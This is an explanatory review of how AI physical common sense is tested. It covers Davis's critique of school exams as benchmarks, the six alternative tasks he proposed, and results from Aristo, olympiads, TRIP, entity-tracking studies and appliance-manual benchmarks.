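# Testing physical common sense in AI without exam questions: reading, explaining, altered situations, planning, design and robot guidance

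## The case against exam questions and the six tasks proposed instead

Physical common sense is the untaught everyday knowledge of how objects, materials and bodies behave, such as that a watermelon does not fit in a sandwich bag or that opening a window in winter makes a room colder. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to give machines this knowledge since the 1970s. They measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The easiest kind to mark is the short-answer test, where every answer is a choice, a word or a number that the marker can check against a key.

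School science exams consist largely of such questions, and they come ready-made. Between 2005 and 2013, researchers proposed several of these exams as goals for AI, including the SAT, which American students take when they apply to college, and the New York State Regents science exam for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought this was a mistake. He explained why in a 2014 position paper, *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (revised 2018), and ended it with six kinds of task he would prefer researchers to use.

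### What the exams leave out

Exam writers want to tell students apart, so they ask about the parts of a subject that students find difficult and skip whatever every student would get right. This works well enough with people because a student who can do the hard parts almost certainly knows the easy ones, but the same inference isn't justified for a machine. Davis imagined a program that could manipulate the equations of general relativity but had no knowledge of how things work in the ordinary world.

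Davis's examples of what "any fool knows" are deliberately dull. You can't fit a watermelon into a sandwich bag by folding it, though you could cut off a piece that fits. You can't see in the dark, but you can still feel things. He thought that working scientists constantly rely on this sort of knowledge. Chemistry textbooks don't explain that liquid pours from a test tube into a beaker, or that it ends up on the table if someone holds the tube upside down, but a reader has to know both to follow an experiment.

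Different questions are also difficult for people and for machines. A fourth-grade Regents question asks for the name of the movement of soil by wind or water. Children have to learn the word "erosion", whereas a program in 2015 could search the web for the phrase and find dozens of pages that defined it. Davis made the same contrast in a later chapter for the OECD, *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*. He wrote that a program might correctly answer an eighth-grade exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron as it melts and still fail on "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?"

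Davis tried to check whether exam questions require everyday knowledge without asking for it directly, so that a program could not pass without it. The real SAT physics papers were not public, so he sorted the questions in a 75-question practice test from the test-preparation company Kaplan by what they required. Eight drew on real-world knowledge, most of them in very minor ways. Only one drew on it extensively. In that question, a passenger in an aeroplane with the window shades down lets a ring hang from a chain, sees it point straight at the floor, and has to work out whether the plane could be speeding up.

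Davis used a strict standard, as he admitted. He did not count questions that mentioned a "car" that could have been called "a mass", or that used pulleys, strings or resistors in their usual textbook roles. A more generous reader would have found more than eight questions that needed everyday knowledge, and the count comes from one person sorting one practice test. Still, even double the count would leave nearly four-fifths of the test requiring no everyday knowledge.

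Davis considered the fourth-grade Regents exam a different case because practically all of its questions involve the real world. He thought the biology questions had some value, but he criticized the physics questions. There were few of them (only 13 of the 45 on the 2014 paper), they tested rather random facts, and some were faulty. One from the 2011 exam asks why a student's bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The expected answer is that the smooth road has less friction. But a bicycle wheel rolls without sliding, so once there is enough friction to stop it slipping, extra friction should hardly matter. Davis suggested that a rough road is slow because the rider keeps going up and down, but a test-taker who gave that answer would lose the mark.

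A question on the 2014 exam paper gives the noon temperature in a New York city on four successive Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and students must predict the fifth. The expected answer is 54. Weather does not behave like this, and Davis was appalled that an exam would teach children that it does. For AI, he worried that a programmer could get 54 with a rule that fills in the next term of any arithmetic sequence followed by a blank, without the program understanding anything else about the question. A program that recognizes the question as nonsense would be far harder to write and would earn no marks for doing so. If a benchmark contains many such items, researchers will be tempted to build good test-takers instead of good physical reasoners.

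Programs can also learn shortcuts that nobody intended. Davis described a collection of sentence pairs in which a program had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Programs did well, but they later turned out to do fairly well even without the first sentence, because the paid workers who wrote the second sentences had habits, such as adding "not" whenever they needed a contradiction.

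### The defence of standardized tests

Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle on Aristo, a program for answering school science questions. They answered Davis directly. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) argued that a test of machine intelligence should be measurable, hard to game and graded in difficulty, and that it should motivate people to work on it. They argued that standardized exams do well on all these counts, letting researchers make early progress on easy questions while the hard ones stay out of reach. They wanted exams to be one part of a larger battery of tests and did not claim that an exam is sufficient.

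On the main point, they agreed with Davis that no exam asks anything like whether you can fold a watermelon, but they denied that exams therefore don't test such knowledge. In one question, a student reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking, and the test-taker has to say which property she can most likely identify. They argued that choosing "shape" over "color" requires knowing that touch detects shape and that a person who isn't looking can't see color. Another question has two identical plants, one near a sunny window and one in a dark room. Answering it requires knowing that a plant someone puts near a window is then near the window, which is about as obvious as anything in Davis's collection.

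Clark and Etzioni also used the bicycle question as a good example. In their view, the test-taker has to imagine two situations and reason that a smoother road means less friction, and less friction means more speed. Davis considered this reasoning bad physics. Clark and Etzioni showed that a sensible way for a person to reach the answer uses common sense, but Davis objected that a program may reach it another way. Neither article settles whether a program *must* go through such steps to get the mark.

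They also argued against hand-written alternatives. People who write common-sense questions risk building in their own idea of common sense, whereas exams offer a natural variety that no AI researcher chose. Davis had already considered this worry, comparing AI researchers who write their own tests to foxes in charge of the chicken coop. He called the worry legitimate but expected less distortion from this than from giving machines a test meant for people.

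He also answered other arguments for using exams. One, which he called the "argument from laziness", is that exams already exist, so nobody has to create them. He replied that good evaluation takes a lot of work, and that borrowing someone else's test does not avoid it. Nobody in computational linguistics would measure progress by scores on the SAT's English paper. Another argument is that professionals have vetted the questions and recorded how people do on them. In response, he pointed to the faulty questions above and added that human norms are of little use here. A program has no mental age, so it hardly matters which questions a five-year-old can answer and which need a seventeen-year-old.

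Public acceptance was the one advantage of exams he took seriously. People understand what it means to pass the SAT, but they will be suspicious of a researcher whose program passes a test the researcher made, especially one that looks absurdly easy. However, people also assume that a program that passes an exam has the other abilities of humans who pass it. When a team gave a preschool IQ test to a system based on ConceptNet, a network of common-sense facts, one magazine announced in a headline that AI was as smart as a four-year-old, although the system could not make up a story or follow directions as four-year-olds do.

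### Questions that are easy for people

A year later, Davis (2015) proposed something of a compromise in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, which *AI Magazine* printed in 2016. The tests he described are still multiple choice, but a person writes each question by hand to be easy for people and hard for computers. He called them SQUABU, for "Science QUestions Appraising Basic Understanding", and sketched a basic version that any ten-year-old in a developed country should pass and a harder one for people who have finished high-school physics.

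Most of the article is advice on where machines were weak in 2015. One weakness was reasoning about time, as in the question of whether any horses owned by a Virginia farmer who died more than 200 years ago are still alive. A program could look up how long horses live, but it would also have to infer that the horses were alive when he owned them. Davis also asks where Ed was born if, at the time, his father was in Boston and his mother was in Los Angeles. In another example, George pours a little bleach into his milk and wonders if he can drink the milk as long as he doesn't swallow the bleach. Davis liked impossible situations because people don't write on the web that they are impossible. Since a program would soon learn to answer "impossible" every time, he balanced these with situations that are possible but pointless, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon.

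The high-school questions often start from a laboratory experiment and change something. One set describes heating potassium chlorate in a test tube and collecting the oxygen in an upside-down beaker full of water. What happens if the beaker has a hole in its base? What if all the glassware is stainless steel? (The experiment still works, but nobody can see the result.)

Davis had a better reason for using multiple-choice questions than ease of marking. He wrote that common-sense reasoning is a small part of a broad task such as controlling a robot, and probably the part where work brings the least short-term benefit, so researchers will neglect it and improve everything else. This is a problem for his own 2014 list, which consists mostly of broad tasks. A robot may do well because its cameras and grippers got better, even if its common-sense reasoning did not.

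He did not test the questions on anyone. He was confident about the ten-year-olds but noticeably less so about the high-school students; he felt only that they should do well.

### The staked plant and the six tasks

Long before the argument about exams, Davis had worked on what it would look like to understand a physical situation, as opposed to answering a question about it. In 1998 he used the example of a gardener with a valuable plant on a long, delicate stem. To protect the plant from the wind, the gardener pushes a stake into the ground beside it and ties the plant to the stake with string. Few people would invent this trick, but nearly everyone can see why it works, and Davis named four ways in which they can show that they understand it.

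They can explain why staking a plant works. Wind might bend the stem until it snaps, the string stops it from bending far, and the stake holds the string because it is stiff and stuck in the earth. They can stake a plant themselves, which takes some reasoning as well as hands and eyes, since the description never mentions that the string has to go around both stake and plant. They can adapt the method to a plant that is collapsing under its own weight, or replace it with something else, such as a metal frame. And they can answer questions about variants of the situation, in which one or more details are changed. For example, the stake might only stand on the ground, the gardener might tie the string to the plant and forget the stake, or the string might be a cobweb. Davis thought this last ability the most revealing, because one quickly runs out of stock answers.

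In 2014 Davis listed the six tasks with only a few words on each. He cited his 1998 article, the one with the gardener, beside the task about variants. He did not link the other tasks to that article, but most of them correspond to one or two of the four abilities.

| Task on the 2014 list | What the AI system does | Nearest ability in the plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding texts | Follows a textbook, an equipment manual or a story that relies on physical knowledge | No exact match; closest to explaining |
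| Essay answers | Answers an exam question in full sentences instead of picking an option | Explaining |
| Variants of physical situations | Works out what a changed detail does to the outcome | Answering questions about variants |
| Work with planners | Supplies physical reasoning to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given state to a goal | Carrying out, on the reasoning side; adapting |
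| Work with design programs | Supplies physical reasoning to software for designing devices | Adapting |
| Guidance for robots | Directs a machine that acts on real objects | Carrying out |

Reading doesn't fit easily among the gardener's four abilities, because a person using those already has the situation in mind, while a reader must first work it out from a text that leaves most of it unsaid. Design also goes beyond adapting, since an engineer may start with no earlier solution.

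Davis conceded that these tasks would be harder to score than short-answer tests. He preferred "working on the right problem with an imperfect metric" to having a perfect metric for the wrong one.

### How machines have done on exams since

Aristo's exam scores rose quickly. When Clark and Etzioni wrote their defence, it scored 75% on fourth-grade Regents questions, 63% on eighth-grade ones and 41% on twelfth-grade ones, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Three years later, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported scores of 91.6% for eighth grade and above 83% for twelfth grade in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019). Most of the gain came from components that used early language models. A language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text. Current ones learn to continue a text, and people use them to answer questions and carry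 out tasks.

Aristo attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which the team estimates make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Nearly half of the exam consists of questions that include a diagram and require a written answer.

The result was solid within its limits. Clark and colleagues retrained one of Aristo's main components on the answer options alone, with the question hidden, and it scored about 38%, against 25% for guessing. They doubled the number of options to eight, choosing wrong answers to fool it, and its scores fell by about 10%. They also ran Aristo on exams from 2017 to 2019, written after the project began, and it did as well as before. This last check rules out that Aristo had simply learned its own test questions, but it does less to answer Davis's complaint that the Regents exams reuse very similar problems from year to year.

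The team then gave Aristo some simple tasks outside the exams, without training it on them. It handled "not" well in simple cases but did badly on counting questions, such as how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it, and gets the milk. It scored 6% on these, well below chance, mainly because it had a slight bias toward the option "three", which was hardly ever right. The team noted that Aristo could do these tasks almost perfectly if trained on them, so the 6% doesn't measure what such a system could learn. It does show that a program could score above 90% on eighth-grade science questions without having learned to count to two, which is the sort of gap Davis had warned of. Clark and colleagues agreed with him on this and wrote that exams are only a partial test of machine intelligence.

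In 2014 Davis expected that solving exam questions would almost certainly require major advances in how programs represent knowledge and reason with it, and he ruled out solving them with statistics over surface features. But Aristo got most of the way with language models whose inner workings look nothing like the explicit reasoning he had in mind. If anything, this strengthens his case against the exams, because they required less of what he cared about than he had supposed.

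Olympiads, the international contests for the best pre-university students, have since replaced school exams as tests for AI. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) covers the astronomy and astrophysics contest, where OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the gold-medal range on every data-analysis exam from 2022 to 2025. *P1-VL* (2026) covers 13 physics olympiad exams, and Gemini 3 Pro reached gold level on all of them. It averaged 42.7 points, compared with 42.2 for the best human contestants, even though the maximum score was somewhat lower for the models. A system built on Gemini then got full marks on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026). Earlier AI results on those problems ranged from about 72% to 78%.

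In *ScienceArena* (2026), a comparison across thirteen olympiad-style exams, the strongest models outscored the human winners of the international physics and biology olympiads. But the best model on the 2025 chemistry olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still trailed the human winner, with 48.95 points out of 60 against 57.1. At the 2026 physics olympiad, Huawei's assistant Celia took the theory exam alongside the students and scored 28.6 out of 30 under the official marking rules. That score comes from a promotional article, *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线* (2026), carried by 千龙网 (Qianlong, a Beijing news site). The article includes a statement from the olympiad's secretariat calling the result a historic milestone.

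Physics benchmarks at university and research level seemed for a while to be the exception, in large part because of bad marking. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed the questions, official solutions and models' answers in six such benchmarks. They traced most of the "wrong" answers they examined to a faulty answer key, a grading error or an unclear question. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of HLE, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. The physicists dropped some questions they could not repair, so the before and after scores are not for quite the same test. Still, the conclusion that closed-answer physics is nearly used up as a measure seems right.

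This audit counts against one of Davis's claims. He dismissed the vetting of standardized tests, saying that it is "not terribly difficult to come up with correct tests". Yet specialists who wrote research-level benchmarks for AI, without any of the constraints on school exams, still got many answers wrong. Davis also made mistakes when he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote 105 original science and mathematics problems for *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023). They later found that they had miscalculated one answer, and they discarded another problem after discovering that its answer is an open research question.

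None of these scores bears directly on the watermelon example. Olympiad papers consist almost purely of questions that people find hard, so on Davis's argument a perfect mark tells us little about how a model handles easy ones. The natural check is to give current models his own easy questions, but few results of this kind have been published. In 2022 he told OpenAI's GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow had to be born. Davis warned in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) that he had to some extent picked examples that GPT-3 got wrong. The wording was also misleading in a way that the original multiple-choice question was not, because asking "when" implies that the cow will come back. When asked whether a dead cow named Bess would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 correctly answered no.

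The closest thing to a repeated test uses the problems Davis wrote with Aaronson. Of these, 53 need no calculation, and some resemble his astronomy questions. Eight are about what an astronaut on the moon sees during an eclipse. Davis and Aaronson thought anyone with an elementary-school understanding of the subject could answer them. In 2023, GPT-4 with a tool for running code got 31 of the 53 completely right. Davis (2024), *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview got 48 right a year later, although it lists six problems as wrong, not five. Most of the misses were about eclipses. The model gave correct answers for an astronaut on the near side of the moon, then repeated them for one on the far side, where the moon blocks the view of the earth. The problems had been online for a year by then, but Davis doubted that this explained much of the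 improvement.

o1-preview is now more than two years old. Davis's own page of *Reports on Informal Experiments* runs to July 2025 and lists no run of either the 2014 or the SQUABU questions on a recent model, and nobody else seems to have published one. Current models may well get nearly all of them right. Both sets have been on the open web for about a decade, answer options and all, so even a perfect score would now be hard to interpret.

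## Reading stories, manuals and textbooks with physical content

Writers leave out most of what happens in a physical scene because they expect readers to fill it in. A few years before Davis put understanding texts on his list of six tasks, he tried to write down exactly what readers fill in. Davis (2011), in *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning in Interpreting Text and Narrative*, went through a dozen short texts, five of them from literature, and worked out the spatial reasoning behind each one. (A journal printed the paper in 2013.)

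One of the texts comes from Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Benjamin Bunny*. Benjamin spots a cat and hides himself, Peter Rabbit and some onions under a large basket. The cat then sits on top of the basket for five hours. Potter leaves the reader to work out that the cat can't see the rabbits, that the rabbits can't get out without lifting an edge of the basket, and that lifting it would disturb the cat.

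Most of this follows from the fact that the basket and the ground enclose a space with the rabbits inside and the cat outside, so any path between them has to cross the basket or the ground. The rabbits are stuck because they can't go through solid things, and the cat can't see them because light can't go through opaque things, which is also why, as Potter mentions, it was dark under there. The inference about disturbing the cat also depends on where she is. If she were lying beside the basket, the rabbits might be able to lift an edge without moving her.

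Another text is a single sentence, in which a trophy won't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small. "It" has to be the suitcase, but if "small" is changed to "large", "it" has to be the trophy. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed collecting pairs like this, called Winograd schemas, as a test for machines. Davis tried four definitions of "smaller" and found problems with all of them. He concluded that the reader doesn't need an exact definition, only the knowledge that a trophy can't be too small to fit into a suitcase.

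The hardest passage is the death of Bill Sikes in *Oliver Twist*. Sikes is on a roof, with a mob after him. He ties one end of a rope to a chimney, makes a noose in the other end so that he can lower himself, and has just put the loop over his head when he loses his balance and falls. Dickens never states the cause of death. Davis argued that a reader who understands the passage also knows what would have happened if Sikes had stumbled before he tied the rope, or after he got the loop under his armpits, or if the chimney had given way. Davis later listed questions about such variants as a separate task, but it overlaps a good deal with reading.

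Davis started by translating each inference into logic and gave up a little over halfway through because the formulas were getting too complicated. He had abandoned a project on buttons in the 1980s for the same reason, and he didn't think anyone had come closer since. Learning from large collections of text, as nearly all the systems in the rest of this section did, seemed even less promising to him.

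He also saw two problems with turning reading into a test. First, good passages are rare. You can read all of *Pride and Prejudice* and hardly need a spatial inference. He had hoped that technical writing would be richer, but he found little he could use in laboratory assignments for first-year chemistry students. Second, nobody knew how to score such varied inferences, so he suggested putting off evaluation until researchers understood the task better.

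### TRIP and its three scores

Storks, Gao and colleagues at the University of Michigan dealt with the shortage of passages by paying people to write them, and with the scoring problem by checking a system's reasons as well as its answer. *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (2021) describes the resulting test, TRIP.

In one pair of stories, Ann sits down in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. She then writes in the book in one version and hears the telephone ring in the other. The system has to pick the plausible story, find the two sentences in the other story that conflict, and name the physical state behind the conflict. Here the sentences about unplugging and ringing conflict because unplugging the telephone leaves it without the power it needs to ring.

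A ringing telephone is ordinary, so a system can't spot the bad story from the last sentence alone. Storks and colleagues made sure of this when they collected the stories. One group of online workers wrote plausible stories of at least five sentences about ordinary events at home. Other workers then made each story implausible by replacing one sentence with another that was plausible by itself. This ruled out sentences such as one about a woman frying eggs on a printer, which a program could reject just because the words rarely occur together.

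The collection has 675 plausible stories and 1,472 implausible ones. For each sentence, annotators recorded what must be true of the people and objects before the event and what is true afterwards, using 20 attributes such as whether something is solid, wet, open or powered. They produced about 36,600 of these labels. A second annotator labelled part of the data to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was higher on which sentences conflict (0.929) than on the physical states (0.79).

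TRIP has three scores:

- **Accuracy** is the share of test cases in which the system picks the plausible story.
- **Consistency** is the share in which it picks the plausible story and also finds the conflicting pair of sentences.
- **Verifiability** is the share in which it does both of these and also gets the physical states behind the conflict right.

A case counts towards consistency only if it also counts towards accuracy, and towards verifiability only if it also counts towards consistency. All three scores are shares of the same total, so each can be no higher than the one before. If a system picks the plausible story because it understands the physics, the three scores should be close together.

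In 2021, Storks and colleagues built systems on three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and found that accuracy was far higher than verifiability. Their headline figures are up to 78% accuracy and up to 11% verifiability, but these come from different systems. The system with 78.3% accuracy had zero verifiability and 2.8% consistency, compared with about 11% consistency for random answers. The team had trained it on every part of the task, including the choice of story. When they left the choice of story out of the training, RoBERTa's verifiability rose from 0.9% to 10.6% and its accuracy fell by less than two points. All these figures come from validation stories, which researchers use to compare versions of a system before the final test. On the test stories, the best accuracy was 72.9% and the best verifiability was 9.1%.

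RoBERTa reached 97% when the team trained it only to pick the right story, with none of the steps in between. This is the paper's most telling result, though it takes up only a couple of sentences, because it means TRIP would have been nearly solved when it came out if it had been an ordinary two-choice test.

A system with low verifiability may still have understood some of what it read. In about a fifth of the validation cases, RoBERTa picked the right story and got the physical states right but failed to find the conflict between them. A system also has to describe the physics with the annotators' 20 attributes, and the annotators didn't fully agree on how to use them, so even a careful person would probably score below 100%.

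Researchers soon raised the English scores. According to *From Heuristic to Analytic* (2023), the best systems by then had almost perfect accuracy, but consistency reached only 77.3% and verifiability 32.4%. Nobody seems to have published TRIP scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, which might well do much better.

The closest recent evidence in English comes from a test with pictures. *World Models in Words* (2026) compares the answers of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with the physical states and changes they describe on the way to those answers. The rate of correct answers resting on an invalid description was above 30% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and between 35% and 42% for smaller models. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, became less accurate when the researchers gave them the correct description to work from. Opus 4.7 lost 9 points when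 given the correct starting state and 13 when given the correct changes. The researchers suspect that the supplied format interfered with how these models check themselves. If that's right, a model's written steps may be a poor guide to how it reached the answer, and a test like TRIP would be measuring how well a model can justify its answers on request.

### The same test in Italian and Basque

In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) of the University of the Basque Country ran all three tiers on newer models, though not in English. They started from an Italian collection modelled on TRIP, translated its 356 stories into standard Basque by hand, and had a language model adapt them to the Western dialect.

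The task differs slightly from TRIP's. The system sees one story at a time and judges whether it is plausible. In a typical story, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on. The water gets hot and he adds a tea bag. An implausible version either changes a sentence, so that the water gets cold, or swaps two sentences, so that George puts the glass in the microwave before he fills it.

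Bengoetxea and colleagues tested eight models. The two largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Latxa (which had extra training in Basque), did best by far. Both have 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Language | Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Llama 3.1 70B | 87.6% | 65.3% | 36.4% |
| Italian | Latxa 70B | 86.0% | 60.3% | 40.2% |
| Standard Basque | Llama 3.1 70B | 84.8% | 47.7% | 26.8% |
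| Standard Basque | Latxa 70B | 81.5% | 48.1% | 30.5% |
| Western Basque | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.2% | 35.6% | 17.6% |
| Western Basque | Latxa 70B | 80.3% | 46.9% | 28.0% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because two-thirds of the stories are implausible and a program that called every story implausible would score 67%. In standard Basque, all six smaller models scored below that.

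The columns also have different denominators. Accuracy covers all 356 stories, while consistency and verifiability cover only the 239 implausible ones, so a later score could be higher than an earlier one, which TRIP's original scoring rules out. The drop remains, and is a little steeper than in the table, when only the implausible stories are counted. In Italian, Llama recognized 92% of them as implausible, found the conflict in 65% and named the right physical state in 36%.

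Stories with swapped sentences were much harder for the models than stories with a changed sentence. In standard Basque, Latxa's verifiability was 18% with swapped sentences and 44% with a changed one. Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at reasoning about order. They may be right, but the microwave story suggests another possible reason. Putting an empty glass in a microwave and then pouring water into it is strange but possible, so it is reasonable to label that story plausible.

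Latxa lost very little accuracy in the Western dialect, whereas Llama lost about ten points. The researchers credit Latxa's training in Basque. However, Latxa also wrote the dialect version, so it may have had an advantage in reading its own text, which included a few invented words such as "totame" for tomato.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the study includes no leading commercial model. The study's scores are therefore better evidence of how a two-year-old open model performs in a language with little training text than of what AI can do now.

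### Following objects through a story

To follow the telephone story, the reader has to remember, three sentences later, that the telephone has no power. Researchers use the term entity tracking for the skill of keeping up with where things are and what state they are in as a text goes on. The text doesn't state every change. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, gives the example of Mary, who picks up a football and walks into the kitchen. The football is now in the kitchen too, although the sentence about walking doesn't mention it.

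Language models were bad at tracking until fairly recently. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) gave models descriptions of three people standing in a line who then swapped places up to ten times. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered well about the starting positions, but after two swaps it did no better than chance at saying whether one person was to the left or right of another. GPT-4o still answered almost every question correctly after ten swaps.

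*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) compares models with people. It uses a program to generate short stories about someone tidying a room, at five levels of complexity. Each story is followed by a question about where one of the objects is. At the first level, Dora puts a book into a basket. At the fourth, Anna puts a postcard into a box, notices a scarf in a basket, moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch into the box. The fifth level has four objects and four places, and only the models attempted it.

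When the 48 human participants typed the answer themselves, they got 87.2% right at the first level and 65.0% at the fourth. When they chose between two answers, they got 89.0% and 76.0%. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so people weren't just forgetting the earlier sentences. They seem to have struggled with the number of things to keep track of. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open models with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect at all five levels.

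The comparison is not quite even. People had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, while a model has the whole text available when it answers. But Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which raised the human averages. Large models can still do this task almost without error. On the easier version, where a model only has to assign a higher probability to the correct continuation than to a wrong one, even a model with 410 million parameters reached the human level.

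The main limit is that objects in these stories change only their location. Nothing melts, breaks, gets wet or loses power. The stories also mention every move, so they don't require inferences like the one about Mary's football.

The study also shows how little physical knowledge the task requires. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the ordinary objects with made-up words such as "pothlard" and with things that can't fit in a drawer, such as a volcano or a cathedral. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. They take this as evidence that the models follow the events of the story rather than relying on which objects usually go where, which seems right. But it also means a system can get full marks without knowing that a cathedral doesn't fit into a bag, which is the sort of knowledge Davis's watermelon question was about.

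The Basque results support the same conclusion. When the physical state behind a conflict was an object's location, Latxa named it correctly in about 9% of cases, averaged over the three language versions. There were only 33 such cases, and Latxa had to find the conflicting sentences first. Still, models of this size are evidently much better at following where an object is than at explaining that its location makes a story impossible.

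A model can also score well on tracking while using a faulty method. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside several open models working on a simpler task, in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes some changes and then asks about one box. They found that the models gather the relevant information only at the end, when it becomes clear which box the question is about, and saw no sign that the models update a picture of the boxes after each sentence. When the text says to remove an object from a box, the models attach a kind of "removed" mark to the object's name without tying it to that box.

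This shortcut works in the usual test because no two objects there have the same name. Tang and colleagues identified situations where it should fail and wrote 300 new examples of each. In one situation, a hat is in box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from box *0*. The hat should stay in box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out of that box in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and one pill was removed, the larger model left out both in 27% of cases. Its error rate was only 1% when an object was removed and later put back. The hat instruction is admittedly odd, and a human reader might suspect a misprint, but the pill example is not odd in this way.

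Liu argues that one question at the end of a story is a poor test because it checks only the final state. Liu tried to read the position of every object after every sentence from the internal activity of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. A decoder trained to predict object locations directly was right 51.5% of the time. When the decoder instead first predicted where each person was and who was holding what, then applied a rule that a held object is wherever its holder is, it got 98.1% of the positions right, and every position right in 83% of the stories. The result suggests that the model keeps the information needed for the inference about the football, but because Liu wrote the rule, it doesn't show whether the model combines that information.

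### Reading a manual and operating the appliance

Someone who has read a story can show that they understood it only by answering questions, but someone who has read the manual for an unfamiliar microwave can show it by heating some bread. If they set the knobs correctly, they understood the manual well enough, and nobody has to grade an answer that could be worded in many ways.

*CheckManual* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a benchmark. It uses appliances because common sense isn't enough to operate them. Two knobs on an oven may look the same, and you need the manual to know that one sets the temperature and the other the time. Since manufacturers own the copyright in real manuals, the team made its own from computer models of appliances. They had GPT-4o invent a function for every knob and button and write matching tasks and manuals. People checked the results and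 corrected mistakes such as an oven knob that went up to 500°C. The collection has 1,107 manuals for 369 appliances, with 1,464 tasks of up to 18 steps.

In the most realistic version, the system gets a task, a camera view and the manual, and controls a robot gripper in a simulator, a program that models the physical world. After each step, the simulator checks the part that should have moved. A knob must be within 30 degrees of its target, and a button must travel more than a quarter of its range. One wrong step fails the whole task. A second score, the completion rate, gives credit for the steps before the first mistake.

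Long and colleagues built a system that used GPT-4o to read the manuals, and it completed 2.9% of the tasks. This figure is very weak evidence of how well the system read, because it also had to recognize the parts and move them, and an error at any step made it fail the task. In an easier version, the benchmark supplied the positions of the parts and the system only had to write a plan. It got about 21% of these plans entirely right, even though GPT-4o had written the manuals.

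They also ran the system without the manual, which is a good way to check whether a score depends on reading. Success in the simulator fell from 2.9% to 0.6%. On the planning task, the manual's benefit varied a lot between kinds of appliance. For one kind, the system got 60% of its plans right with the manual and 48% without it. For another, it got 14% right with the manual and 20% without it. Some appliances are evidently easy enough to guess, so a good score on those is evidence of common sense rather than reading.

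Invented manuals may also be easier or harder than real ones. *RealAppliance* (2025) criticizes them because their text and pictures look quite different from those in real manuals, and introduces a benchmark with 100 real manuals, each matched to a detailed simulated appliance. Long, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on it in *Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning*. The models got the relevant pages, a picture of the appliance and a list of permitted actions, and had to write out the whole procedure in advance, including how far to turn each knob.

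General-purpose models almost never produced a fully correct procedure. GPT-5 did so for 1.2% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2.5%, and GLM-4.5V, the best of them, for 2.7%. Long and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, AppliancePlan, on about 54,000 tasks generated from other manuals, and it reached 31.4%. On a real robot with six household appliances, AppliancePlan succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.

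GPT-5 may be able to read a microwave manual despite its score. The scoring is all or nothing, so long procedures are harder to pass. A reader who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete eight steps, a typical length for tasks in AppliancePlan's training data, without a mistake only 43% of the time. AppliancePlan was also trained on thousands of procedures written with the same set of actions as the test, while the other models had to learn the format from the prompt.

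Some results seem to reflect problems with format rather than understanding. In another part of the benchmark, the models receive a correct plan and the steps so far, and only have to choose the next action after something has gone wrong. Most general-purpose models got between 25% and 32% of these right, not far behind AppliancePlan's 37%. GLM-4.5V, which was the best of them at writing whole procedures, got 0.1%. A model that can write a complete procedure should be able to choose a single step, so it probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

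Results for ApBot, an earlier system that reads manuals, show how much test conditions matter. In *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (2025), a real robot running ApBot had an average success rate of 90% on nine tasks with a blender, a water dispenser and an induction cooker. Long and colleagues report that ApBot got 2.1% of the procedures right on the benchmark with 100 real manuals. The robot test had only nine tasks, and the benchmark required exact settings in advance, which ApBot's limited set of actions did not allow for.

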